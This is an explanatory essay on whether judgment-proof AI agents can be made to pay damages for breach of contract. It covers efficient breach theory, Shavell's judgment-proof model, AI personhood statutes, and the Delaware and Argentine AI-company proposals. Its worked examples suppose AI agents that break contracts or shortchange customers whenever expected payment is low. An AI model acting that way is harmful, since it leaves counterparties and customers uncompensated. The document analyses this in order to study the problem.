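# Judgment-proof AI agents and damages for breach of contract

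## Contracts, damages and agents that own nothing

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay some or all of what a court orders it to pay. The usual examples are a person without savings and a company without assets. AI agents also fit the description. These are AI systems that act for someone by computer, for example by negotiating, buying or selling. An agent can agree to a price, place an order and then break the agreement, but it has no money of its own to cover the loss. Often this does no harm, because a solvent company stands behind the agent and pays. It becomes a problem when no such company exists, when nobody can find it, or when the loss is too small for anyone to pursue.

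Some agents already do work of this kind. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna chooses the shop's inventory, sets its prices and hires its employees, and each of these tasks involves contracts. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, and the counterparty is the other side of the contract, to whom the principal owes performance.

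A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. A breach is a failure, without a legal excuse, to do what the contract requires. The law recognises some excuses, such as a fire that destroys the hall a concert promoter had hired, but a better offer from somebody else is not one of them.

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, the ordinary remedy for breach is expectation damages, the sum of money that puts the counterparty where performance would have put it. Suppose the agent running a shop orders 200 candles from a supplier at $10 each and then cancels without excuse. The supplier sells them to another buyer for $7 each. Performance would have brought the supplier $2,000 and the resale brought $1,400, so expectation damages are $600.

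The shop's gain from cancelling doesn't change that sum. If cancelling saved the shop $5,000, it still owes $600, and courts rarely add punitive damages for a plain breach of contract. A shop that knows this can treat the $600 as the price of cancelling. Real awards tend to fall somewhat short of the counterparty's whole loss. Courts leave out losses that the breaching party could not have foreseen when it made the contract, that the counterparty cannot prove with reasonable certainty, or that the counterparty could have avoided. In the United States, each side also generally pays its own lawyers, win or lose.

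A court can instead order the party in breach to do what it promised. Common-law courts reserve this remedy, called specific performance, for cases where money would be a poor substitute, such as a sale of land or of a unique painting. German law starts from the opposite rule and gives the counterparty a claim to performance itself. Specific performance has the same weakness as damages when the party in breach is software that owns nothing. People obey such orders because a judge can fine or jail those who defy them, but an AI agent has no money to pay a fine and can't be jailed. A judge who wants the agent to perform therefore has to address the order to a person or company that controls it.

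### From breach to payment

To receive the $600 that the law awards, the supplier has to notice the breach, identify a defendant, sue, win and collect. It can fail at any of these steps.

Some breaches are much harder to detect than a cancelled order, and a counterparty that does not know it has lost anything will not make a claim. For example, an agent might promise to keep a price list confidential and then pass it on, promise to look for the cheapest carrier and never look, or deliver a dataset with one record in fifty missing.

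The supplier must next find out who the agent's principal is. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer scientists usually model an agent as a relation between two parties, the user and the software, whereas the law of agency (the rules about people who act for others) also covers the third party with whom the agent deals. That third party needs to know who the principal is, both to decide whether to do business and to know who is liable in a dispute. An opinion piece on automated companies, iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*, likewise says that when a company managed by AI breaks a contract, the injured customer must first find out whom to claim against.

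Under a long-standing rule of agency law, a human broker who makes a contract without saying for whom is ordinarily a party to it, so the counterparty can sue the broker as well as the principal. If an AI system takes the broker's place, the counterparty can sue only the principal. The principal's anonymity therefore harms the counterparty more when the agent is an AI system than when it is a person, even if the principal is no harder to identify.

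Once the supplier knows whom to sue, it has to decide whether suing is worth it. Filing fees, a lawyer's time and days away from the business can easily exceed $600. Small-claims courts lower the cost, but they help little against a defendant in another country. If suing isn't worth it, the supplier writes off the loss, even though it knows who broke the contract and how much the breach cost.

A counterparty that sues must prove that a contract existed, that the other side broke it, and how much it lost. It must also show that the agent's act counts as the principal's act, which lawyers call attribution. American law accepts that electronic agents can bind a principal (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but it gives courts some discretion over when attribution is appropriate. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, expects the answer to depend on how much authority the principal gave the agent and what the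 counterparty could reasonably believe about that authority. The firm considers the question unsettled when a consumer's own agent does the shopping.

A party that wins a suit for damages gets a judgment, which is a court's ruling that the other party owes it a sum. If the debtor does not pay, the creditor has to find the debtor's bank account or other property and ask the court's officers to take it. If the debtor is a company with no money or other property, there is nothing to take, and limited liability ordinarily prevents the creditor from taking the owners' savings.

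The chances at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success once the step before it has succeeded. The supplier then collects with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the $600 claim is worth about $354 on average before legal costs. If the chances of identifying the defendant and of bringing the suit each drop to 50%, the probability falls to about 0.18 and the claim's average value to about $109, even though the contract and the loss are the same.

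The first four steps together make up the enforcement probability, which is the chance that someone notices a breach, traces it, makes a claim and obtains an order to pay. Collection is separate, because a party that is certain to be ordered to pay may still have nothing to pay with.

### Why the agent itself cannot owe the money

Only a legal person can owe a debt. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, defines legal personhood as the recognised ability to bear rights and obligations within a legal system. The rights it lists include owning property, suing and being sued, and opening a bank account. Human beings have this status, and so do companies, which is why a supplier can sue a company.

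AI systems do not have legal personhood under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary in favor of legislators keeping the option open. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that AI agents "likely" will not be treated as legal persons, and says without qualification that they cannot pay damages or appear in court. The firm describes a Canadian case in which an airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong statements about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system has been unable since January 2026 to plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

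In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal authorises an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document, and the agent spends $150. If the agent is a person and the overspend lies outside their authority, they owe the $50 difference. The law relies on the threat of financial and even criminal penalties to keep human agents within their instructions. A software agent faces no such penalties, so somebody else has to pay the $50.

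An AI agent can control money without owning it. Agents hold log-ins to payment accounts, and some control crypto wallets, much as a cashier holds the key to a till without owning the cash inside. A crypto wallet works through a private key, a secret number used to sign transfers. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, so software can use the key as well as a person can. Ownership is a claim that a court will recognise against other people, and an AI agent has no standing to make one. The coins belong to the principal, or to whoever else has the better legal claim to them.

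Since the coins belong to the principal, a creditor with a judgment against the principal is legally entitled to enforce it against them. But to collect, the creditor has to learn that the wallet exists and either get the key or find someone whom a court can order to hand it over. If only the software has the key, there may be no one whom the court can usefully order to do so.

None of this had changed by the end of November 2026, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had made it harder to change by enacting statutes against AI personhood. According to AI Frontiers, these statutes have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights or duties there to lose, and their main result is that judges in those states cannot recognise AI personhood on their own. By contrast, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legislators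 should allow AIs to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for wrongs done to them. No US state has adopted this proposal.

The nearest thing to a change is under way in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies are registered. State officials have drafted a bill for an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that such a company could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, with no human directors or staff. The plan's sponsors, writing in Fortune (2026), say that this legal form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object that it would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. Both sides describe the same arrangement for debts, in which the company would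 owe them and the agent would run the company without owning anything, much as a salaried manager does.

If the bill passes, the candle supplier would have somebody to sue, but it is less clear whether there would be money to collect. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the company's owner would be liable for its debts only if the owner had left it short of capital or used it for fraud or lawbreaking. The bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require applicants to prove that the company is adequately capitalised. Fasken reports that critics are asking what happens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Nobody has introduced the bill yet, and legislators do not return until January 2027.

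Argentina has been debating a similar idea, but with more human liability. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, that the government's bill on automated companies still required a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that there too the company, not a program such as ChatGPT, would hold the rights, debts and assets. In August the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate said the bloc would seek a clearer requirement that humans answer for such companies.

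### Three ways for payment to fail

An agent's lack of assets matters little if the counterparty can get paid by someone else. A customer who returns a defective refrigerator does not need the cashier to be able to afford the refund, because the shop can pay it. There are three ways in which a counterparty may be unable to get paid by anyone.

Damages for an AI agent's breach may go unpaid for three reasons. First, the principal may have no assets. The counterparty knows which company deployed the agent, sues it and wins, but the company is a shell with $40 in the bank. Second, the counterparty may be unable to identify the principal. Somebody may have ample money and may even be legally liable, but the counterparty dealt with an account name and a wallet address and cannot connect either to a person. Third, nobody may pursue the breach, even if the principal is famous and rich. An agent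 that shortchanges each of 100,000 customers by $3 has caused $300,000 of loss, but no single customer has a reason to spend an afternoon recovering $3.

The failures can overlap, but they need different solutions. A deposit that the principal pays in advance helps when the agent has no money to pay damages, but not when a customer never notices the missing $3.

Another proposal does not rely on anyone paying. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use the term "law-following AI" for agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Such an agent would refuse even when the expected penalty is zero.

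It is not obvious that an agent should refuse to break a contract. Many economists of law hold that a party is sometimes right to break a contract if it pays for the other side's loss, and the rule of expectation damages seems to allow this. But their argument depends on the payment. Even if the law lets a party choose between performing and paying, that leaves open what an agent may do when nobody will pay.

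## The case for breaking a contract and paying damages

The idea that a party may either keep a contract or pay for breaking it is older than the economic argument for it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, stated it in his lecture *The Path of the Law* (1897). He described the legal duty to keep a contract as only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

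Holmes advised students to separate law from morality by looking at the law as a bad man would, one who has no conscience but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man wants to know what the courts will do to him, and he doesn't care whether they call a payment a fine or a tax. An AI agent that weighed only penalties would look at the law in the same way. Holmes found support in an old English case, *Bromage v. Genning*, in which one party sued to get a lease the other had promised to grant. Lord Coke objected that someone who makes such a promise means to choose between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes admitted that courts of his time would not go so far. He also set aside the few cases in which a judge orders a person to act and jails them if they refuse.

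Holmes described what courts do and did not claim that anyone gains from it. Economists of law made that claim in the 1970s. Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, trace the modern theory to Robert Birmingham, who wrote in 1970 that the law should encourage a party to abandon a contract if it can still profit after making the other side as well off as performance would have. Richard Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* followed in 1972. In the passage Markovits and Schwartz quote, Posner observed that a party has an incentive to breach if its profit from doing so exceeds the profit the other side loses, and if it owes only that lost profit in damages. He added that "there should be" such an incentive.

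Goetz and Scott (1977), in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, described a contractual obligation as one "to choose between performance and compensatory damages". They called the damages rule efficient because one side receives the same benefit as from performance while the other does better, on the condition that the compensation adequately reflects what performance was worth. If that condition is met, nobody loses, which makes the argument more attractive than most arguments from efficiency, since those often justify hurting some people to help others more.

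### One item and two offers

Suppose a seller's AI agent promises to sell a buyer the only item in stock for 100. The item is worth 150 to the buyer, who has not yet paid. Delivery would leave the buyer 50 better off, so expectation damages for non-delivery are 50. Assume for now that the seller, who is the agent's principal, has plenty of money and pays what it owes.

Before delivery, a rival buyer offers 180. The agent sells to the rival for 80 more than the contract price. The seller pays the original buyer 50 in damages and is still 30 ahead. The original buyer doesn't get the item, but it keeps its 100 and receives 50, so it is as well off as if the seller had delivered. The item goes to someone who will pay 180 for it instead of someone who values it at 150, so total value rises by 30, all of which the seller keeps.

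If the rival offers only 120, breach brings in 20 and costs 50, so the agent performs. The item goes to the buyer, who values it more than the rival does.

The contract price doesn't affect which of these happens. Let *p* be the price, *v* the buyer's value and *r* the rival's offer. By breaching, the seller gains *r* − *p* and owes *v* − *p* in damages, so breach is profitable only if *r* − *p* > *v* − *p*, which simplifies to *r* > *v*. A seller that cares only about its own profit will therefore sell to whoever values the item most. This holds whether a person or an AI agent compares the two amounts, as long as the seller pays the damages.

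The same reasoning covers a seller whose costs go up. In an example from Markovits and Schwartz, a product is worth 10 to the buyer, and the seller expected to make it for 6 but would now have to spend 15. Making it would cost 5 more than it is worth, so the two sides together do better if the seller compensates the buyer instead. A seller may also do best by delivering part of an order. Goetz and Scott imagine a buyer who orders 75,000 units at $1 each from a seller that later regrets the deal. The seller would owe $15,000 in damages if it delivered nothing, but it does better by delivering 15,000 units and paying $7,500.

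On this view, damages work as a price. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something it forbids. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching summary of the idea, notes that a person's costs jump when they cross into forbidden conduct, but not when they pay a price. It adds that prices work especially well when people differ a lot in what they gain from not complying. Sellers differ in this way, since one has an offer of 180 and another an offer of 120, and a court usually can't tell which is which. A charge of 50 leads the first to sell to the rival and the second to deliver. A fine of 500 for selling to anyone else would make both deliver, unless the first seller could persuade its buyer to release it.

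The charge separates the two sellers only if they expect to pay all of it. Damages must equal the buyer's whole loss, and the buyer must notice every breach. Suing must be free, because otherwise a buyer may settle for less than 50 or give up. The seller must also have the money and pay it. Markovits and Schwartz state further assumptions in their own model, including that a court can find out what performance was worth, that neither side is short of money, and that the deal harms nobody outside it.

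### A promise to deliver or to pay

Markovits and Schwartz defend expectation damages but call the traditional theory of efficient breach "vacuous". They rely on the Coase theorem, which holds that well-informed parties who can bargain at no cost will reach the most valuable outcome whatever rights the law gives them at the start. Suppose our buyer could get a court order for the item itself. A seller with an offer of 180 would then pay the buyer to give up the order. The seller would pay up to 80 and the buyer would want at least 50, so if they split the difference the seller pays 65. A seller with an offer of 120 could pay at most 20, and the buyer would refuse. In both cases the item ends up with the same person as it does under damages, and the choice of remedy changes only how the parties share the extra 30.

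The buyer gets 65 with the right to a court order and 50 without it, but Markovits and Schwartz argue that sellers charge for that right. In their example, a product costs 6 to make and is worth 10 to the buyer, and a second buyer later bids 12. If the first buyer can insist on delivery, the contract price is 8 and the buyer's gain from the contract is 2. When the higher bid arrives, the seller pays the first buyer that 2 plus half of the remaining surplus, or 3 in total, and also keeps 3. If the first buyer can claim only damages, competing sellers bring the price down to 7. Damages are then 10 − 7 = 3, and the seller again keeps 3. A seller that cut its price further, to 6.50, would keep only 2.50 and would do better to offer a contract that lets the buyer insist on delivery. The first buyer therefore receives 3 under either contract, because the discount of 1 makes up for the share of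 the remaining surplus it gives up under damages.

The example relies on competition among sellers, but in Markovits and Schwartz's full model the same result holds in less competitive markets, as long as buyers understand what they are buying. If the two remedies pay the same, the cheaper one is better, and Markovits and Schwartz think damages are usually cheaper. A contract with damages has to cover two outcomes, delivery and non-delivery, while a contract with a right to delivery may have to cover as many as six. Any bargaining over a release also happens when the parties have nothing left to gain from each other. Every dollar the buyer receives comes from the seller, so the seller has reason to stall, and it will resist harder the more it would have to pay.

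They conclude that the seller in an ordinary commercial contract promises either to deliver or to pay the buyer what it would have gained from delivery. They call this the dual performance hypothesis. On this reading, the seller that takes the offer of 180 and pays the buyer 50 has kept its contract. It would breach the contract only if it neither delivered nor paid. They write that "efficient breach" is a myth because a true breach is never efficient.

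Holmes would not have agreed, and in a 1928 letter he complained that people kept attributing this view to him. He denied that anyone who makes a contract promises to pay damages. Frederick Pollock, the English jurist who received the letter, had mocked the idea in 1881. He wrote that a man who orders a coat from his tailor wants the coat and will not believe that he has only bet that it won't arrive.

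Experiments on what people think a contract requires seem to favour Pollock. Markovits and Schwartz report that people assigned the role of the party refusing to perform often say they would pay more than the other side's loss. In another study, most of a group of Israeli students preferred a promise of delivery to a promise of delivery or payment. Markovits and Schwartz reply that the subjects were individuals, not firms, and that in much of this research the question already called non-delivery a breach. These objections are reasonable, but they aren't evidence for the opposite view. Their model shows that a promise to deliver or pay would suit many firms, which is some reason to think that firms make such promises. The model is weaker evidence about consumers who buy from a shop's AI agent, because Markovits and Schwartz limit their argument to commercial parties who know what their contracts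 do.

### Property, promises and the size of the award

In *The Efficient Breach Fallacy*, Friedmann (1989) objected that the same reasoning would also justify taking other people's property. Suppose the buyer already owns the item and values it at 150. A stranger takes it, sells it for 180 and sends the buyer 150. As before, the owner is no worse off in money and total value rises by 30, yet nobody defends efficient theft. If a contract gives the buyer a right to the item itself, the same objection seems to apply to a seller who sells it to someone else and pays damages.

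Holmes had more or less accepted the parallel. He pointed out that a person who wrongfully takes property that can't be returned pays its fair value, and so does a body with legal power to take land for public use. Since the payments are equal, he saw little legal significance in calling one taking wrong and the other right, a view few people will want to accept.

A better reply starts from what the buyer bought. Lawyers now use the terms that Calabresi and Melamed set out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). A property rule means that nobody may take what is yours without your consent, while a liability rule lets somebody take it and pay a sum that a court sets. Markovits and Schwartz argue in *Who Owns What?* that a buyer who bought the particular goods needs a property rule, while one who bought the value of the goods needs only damages. The stranger in the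 example has no contract with the owner, so the owner never agreed to accept money. This answers Friedmann if commercial buyers buy value, so the dispute again depends on what firms mean by their promises.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin raised a different objection in 2007 and restated it in *Could Breach of Contract Be Immoral?* (2009). Breaking a promise is sometimes wrong, and people rightly respond with blame and avoidance as well as a demand for compensation. Courts nevertheless refuse to punish even a gratuitous breach of contract unless it is also some other legal wrong. She argues that if they refuse because punishment might discourage efficient breaches, morally decent citizens cannot accept their reason. This criticism would not apply to courts that declined to punish breach because punishment is hard to administer.

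The efficiency argument against punishing breach is also weaker than it looks. Calleros, in *Punitive Damages, Liquidated Damages, and Clauses Penale in Contract Actions*, argues that parties could still reach the efficient result if courts awarded punitive damages for intentional breach. Goetz and Scott made a similar point about contracts that fix a penalty in advance. If the seller finds a more valuable use for the goods, a buyer entitled to a large penalty has good reason to accept a smaller sum and release the seller from the contract.

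The economist Steven Shavell answers Shiffrin by pointing out that contracts leave out many contingencies. As Markovits and Schwartz report his argument, a party's moral duty in such a contingency is whatever the contract would have required had it covered the point. Sensible parties would not have required delivery where it costs the seller more than it is worth to the buyer. If a seller is willing to pay the buyer's whole loss, that shows delivery would cost it more than that loss, so its breach is not immoral.

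Markovits and Schwartz argue instead that a seller who pays damages has broken no promise. They agree that people ought to keep their promises, but say this doesn't settle what a given promise was. In *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, Charles Fried, a leading defender of the view that contracts are promises, also rejects Shiffrin's argument that a preference for damages over delivery departs from the morality of promising. None of these replies shows that it is fine to break a promise for profit, but neither Shavell nor Markovits and Schwartz need to show that.

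A seller that pays every court order in full can also gain from a wasteful breach, because damages often fall short of the buyer's loss. Suppose our buyer can prove only 30 of its loss of 50, and a rival offers 140. Breach now gains the agent 40 and costs it 30, so it sells to the rival. The buyer is 20 worse off than with delivery, and the item has gone to someone who values it less. Goetz and Scott cite the rule on lawyers' fees as a sign that the law of damages is designed to err toward undercompensation. They add that courts usually value goods at their market price and ignore any special value to the buyer. That does no harm if the buyer can get a substitute in time, but our buyer may not be able to. Wang (2012), in *An Austrian Perspective on Liquidated Damages*, notes that courts also mostly refuse compensation for distress, because it is hard to prove and measure. We can't tell from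 these rules how large the shortfall is in a typical case.

Goetz and Scott propose that courts should enforce the sum the parties agreed on, unless one side obtained it unfairly. A buyer who knows that it could never prove its loss of 50 could then write 50 into the contract. But courts strike out such clauses when the sum looks like a penalty. Markovits and Schwartz concede that when a buyer can't prove its loss, the parties would do better with an enforceable right to delivery. They also warn that a seller facing such a buyer has an incentive neither to deliver nor to pay.

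### When the seller breaks the contract and pays nothing

Now suppose the agent sells to the rival and the buyer receives nothing. Goetz and Scott's argument doesn't justify this breach, because it depends on the buyer getting the equivalent of performance, and this buyer is 50 short. Birmingham and Posner also made payment a condition. Without that condition, the breach still raises the total by 30 when the rival offers 180, but a seller that pays no damages would accept 120 just as readily, and then the total falls.

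Treating damages as the price of breaking a contract also doesn't justify a breach by an AI agent that can't pay them. A shop that puts a price on its goods lets customers take them only if they pay.

Shavell treats a seller's willingness to pay damages as evidence that delivery would have been wasteful. Markovits and Schwartz object that, on this reasoning, the payment would be unnecessary if a court could measure costs and values directly. An agent that breached without paying, but had recorded the offer of 180, could then argue in its defence that its records were equally good evidence of waste. I think this defence fails because the buyer agreed to pay 100 for a contract that included a right to damages, and an unpaid breach takes that right away without compensation. Where there is neither a payment nor a reliable record, there is no evidence to support Shavell's inference.

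Markovits and Schwartz consider a seller that neither delivers nor pays damages to have broken both halves of its promise, which they call immoral as well as unlawful. They would allow punitive damages against a seller that refuses to pay in bad faith because it expects legal costs to keep the buyer out of court. American courts seldom do this. A 1998 survey that they cite found 39 jurisdictions that allowed punitive damages in contract cases only if there was a separate legal wrong. Markovits and Schwartz also recognise that a seller may run short of money after making a contract, and that buyers rarely know all of a seller's finances. They see this as another reason to prefer damages, since a seller in financial difficulty will resist a small bill less than a large one. Their model does not cover a seller that never had any money and never expected to pay.

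Holmes's account neither defends nor clearly condemns breaching a contract without paying damages. If a legal duty is only a prediction of what a court will do, the duty weakens as a judgment becomes less likely. A shell company with $40 in the bank can still expect a judgment against it, but a principal whom nobody can identify can expect none, so on a literal reading of Holmes that principal has no legal duty to keep its agent's contracts. Holmes would not have called such a principal blameless, because he deliberately left blame out of his definition of legal duty.

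## Why damages set no price for a party that cannot pay

Economists first studied parties that cannot pay in the context of accidents, where the person harmed is often a stranger. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, asked how much care people take when they expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause. Both found that such people tend to take too little care. Summers assumed that people consider only their average gains and losses and cannot buy liability insurance. Shavell also considered people who dislike risk and can choose whether to insure.

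Shavell gives the example of a party with assets of $30,000 that causes an accident and is liable for $100,000. It loses $30,000, the same amount it would have lost if the liability had been $30,000, so it treats the two accidents as equally bad. The victim bears the other $70,000, and the party has no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

### How care depends on assets

In Shavell's model, *x* is the injurer's level of care, measured by its cost to the injurer. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as care increases, though each further dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident happens, the victim loses ℓ. The injurer's assets are *y*, which may be less than ℓ.

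The efficient level of care, *x*\*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)ℓ, the cost of care plus the expected loss. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected loss, so 1 + *p*′(*x*\*)ℓ = 0, where *p*′ is the rate at which the probability changes as care increases.

Under strict liability, an injurer owes the full loss ℓ whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was. If it owns enough to pay, it stands to lose all of ℓ and chooses *x*\*. If it owns only *y*, which is less than ℓ, it can lose no more than *y*. A risk-neutral injurer then minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, and stops adding care when 1 + *p*′(*x*)*y* = 0. Because *y* is smaller than ℓ, it takes less care than it should.

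According to Shavell's Proposition 1, an injurer under strict liability takes no care if its assets are low enough, and above that point its care increases with its assets. Even an injurer with some assets may take no care. The first dollar of care costs a dollar whatever the injurer owns, but it reduces expected liability only by the resulting fall in the probability of harm multiplied by the injurer's assets, *y*. If *y* is small, that reduction is less than a dollar, so the injurer doesn't spend the dollar.

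In an example from *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003), an accident is certain if the injurer takes no care, and reducing its probability to 1/*n* costs the natural logarithm of *n*. Suppose the unit of money is $1,000 and the harm is Shavell's $100,000. The efficient choice is to spend about $4,600 on care, which reduces the probability to 1 in 100. An injurer with $30,000 spends about $3,400, which reduces it only to 1 in 30. An injurer with $1,000 or less spends nothing, so the accident is certain.

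| Injurer's assets | Chance of an accident under strict liability | Chance of an accident under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| $30,000 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $40,000 | 2.5% | 1% |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1% |

The last column assumes a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell sets at *x*\*. This rule gives injurers an extra reason to be careful, because those who take due care owe nothing even if an accident happens, whereas under strict liability care only makes them less likely to lose their assets. For the injurer with $40,000, due care costs $4,600 and removes all liability. Its cheapest negligent option is to spend $3,700 on care and accept a 2.5% chance of losing $40,000, for an expected total of $4,700. It therefore chooses due care, even though its assets would cover less than half of the harm. An injurer with $30,000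 still does better by being negligent. Shavell concludes that a lack of assets weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability.

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) points out that this comparison leaves out a common defence. A negligent injurer can avoid paying by showing that care would not have prevented the accident. The defence makes negligence cheaper, and in some of the paper's cases it removes or even reverses the negligence rule's advantage.

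Liability for breach of contract is usually strict. A seller that fails to deliver owes damages even if it took every sensible precaution, unless one of the law's few excuses applies. Under negligence, a shortage of assets is less harmful because a party can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. Most contracts don't offer that protection, so if a principal has little to lose, its AI agent has little financial reason to check the stock before promising an item or to confirm that a shipment has left. Some contracts, including many consultants' contracts, promise only reasonable efforts and work more like the negligence rule.

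The difference between the two rules matters much less for a deliberate breach. A seller that delivers owes nothing under either rule. If it instead sells the item to someone who values it less than the original buyer does, it would be at fault under a negligence rule too, so it would lose the same amount under either rule.

Shavell also considers whether a party will take up a risky activity at all. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because the utility cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the plant brings a benefit of *b*. A utility that considers only expected values builds it whenever *b* exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, but the plant is worth building only if *b* exceeds *x* + *p*(*x*)ℓ. A seller that breaks a contract to take a better offer makes a similar decision, because it weighs its own benefit against a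 loss that falls mainly on someone else.

### A formula for breach

The theory needs some adapting before it applies to a broken contract. In an accident, the harm is uncertain. In a deliberate breach the buyer is sure to lose something, and the uncertainty is about whether the seller will ever have to pay. Let *G* be the seller's gain from breaking the contract, *D* the damages a court would award, and *A* the assets from which the buyer could collect. Let *q* be the enforcement probability, the chance that the breach ends in an order to pay. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write an injurer's liability as min[*D*, *A*], meaning whichever of the two is smaller. A seller that cares only about its own money will then break the contract if

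*G* > *q* × min(*D*, *A*).

This formula adapts the accident models, and neither Summers nor Shavell proved it. It leaves out the seller's legal costs, reputation and any wish to keep its word, so it predicts too many breaches by sellers who care about these things. If *q* is 1 and the seller can pay everything, the formula reduces to *G* > *D*, the ordinary condition for efficient breach.

*A* is whatever the buyer can still reach when it wins a judgment. The timing matters because a breach, unlike most accidents, can bring in money. If a seller resells an item for 120 and the money is still in its account when the buyer wins, the buyer can collect from it. In the example that follows, the principal has already spent or withdrawn the proceeds, and only 10 is left.

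Suppose a rival offers 120 to the seller in the earlier example, whose AI agent has promised a buyer an item for 100, with damages of 50 for non-delivery. A seller that had to pay in full would deliver. A seller with assets of 10 gains 20 from breach and loses only 10, even if a judgment is certain, so its agent sells to the rival. Compared with delivery, the seller is 10 better off and the buyer is 40 worse off. The breach destroys 30 of value, because the item is worth 150 to the buyer and the rival will pay only 120.

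Suppose instead that the seller has plenty of money but the enforcement probability is 0.3. Its expected payment is 0.3 × 50 = 15, still less than the gain of 20, so the agent again sells to the rival and 30 of value is lost. On average, the seller gains 5 and the buyer loses 35. Any buyer who obtains a judgment recovers the full 50, so someone looking only at decided cases would not see a problem.

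If the seller must pay damages in full, it accepts only offers above 150. If it has only 10 in assets, it accepts any offer above 110. If the probability of enforcement is 0.3, it accepts any offer above 115. In the last two cases, accepting an offer below 150 is wasteful.

The contract price also affects whether the seller breaks the contract, though it would not if the seller paid damages in full. If the seller can lose only 10, it breaks the contract whenever a rival offers more than the price plus 10. A buyer that expects a breach and bargains the price down to 80 makes a breach more likely, since the seller will then accept any offer above 90.

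The buyer is even worse off if it pays in advance. If it has paid the 100 and the item doesn't arrive, it loses 150. The seller keeps the 100 whether or not it delivers, so it gains the whole resale price by breaching. If the buyer can recover only 10 from the seller, the seller would resell the item for 11.

### The offer of 180 without payment

At an offer of 180, an unpaid breach still raises total value by 30, since the seller gains 80 and the buyer loses 50. Unpaid breaches are therefore not always wasteful.

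The buyer loses its compensation, and damages no longer separate the offer of 180, which the seller should accept, from the offer of 120, which it should refuse. When the seller has to pay 50, a sale to a rival is evidence that the breach was efficient. If the seller has to pay just 10, the sale shows only that the rival offered more than 110, and the seller should refuse many offers above 110.

The value of the test depends on what rivals tend to offer. Suppose a rival always appears and its offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. If the seller pays damages in full, letting it break the contract adds an average of 12.5 to total value, compared with always delivering. If the seller has only 10 in assets, the average gain falls to 4.5. If it pays nothing, it sells to every rival, and the average gain is zero because the wasteful sales cancel out the good ones. If offers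 range only from 100 to 180, breach without payment reduces total value by an average of 10 compared with always delivering.

### Why larger awards help in only one of the two cases

A court could respond to a low probability of enforcement by raising the award. If only three in ten breaches lead to an order to pay, the court can divide the loss of 50 by 0.3 and order the seller to pay about 167. The seller's expected payment is then 0.3 × 167, or about 50. Its agent refuses the offer of 120 and accepts the offer of 180, as it would if every buyer recovered 50. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages as the typical solution for defendants who often escape liability.

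Raising damages to offset a low probability of enforcement does not help when the seller lacks the assets to pay them. If the seller has only 10 in assets and the enforcement probability is 0.3, its expected payment is 3, whether the court awards 50, 167 or a million.

| Seller's position | Expected payment | Accepts 120? | Accepts 180? | Buyer's average loss from breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample assets, certain enforcement | 50 | No | Yes | 0 |
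| Assets of 10, certain enforcement | 10 | Yes | Yes | 40 |
| Ample assets, *q* = 0.3 | 15 | Yes | Yes | 35 |
| Ample assets, *q* = 0.3, award of 167 | 50 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Assets of 10, *q* = 0.3, award of 167 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 47 |

A larger award can also leave a seller judgment-proof when ordinary damages would not. A seller with 60 could pay ordinary damages of 50 in full, but not an award of 167. Its expected payment under the larger award is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the agent still takes the offer of 120. To set the award correctly, a court must estimate the enforcement probability, which is hardest for hidden breaches because nobody can count the ones buyers never noticed. Even a correct award compensates buyers only on average, since seven in ten receive nothing and the other three receive more than three times their loss. American courts seldom make such awards for a plain breach of contract.

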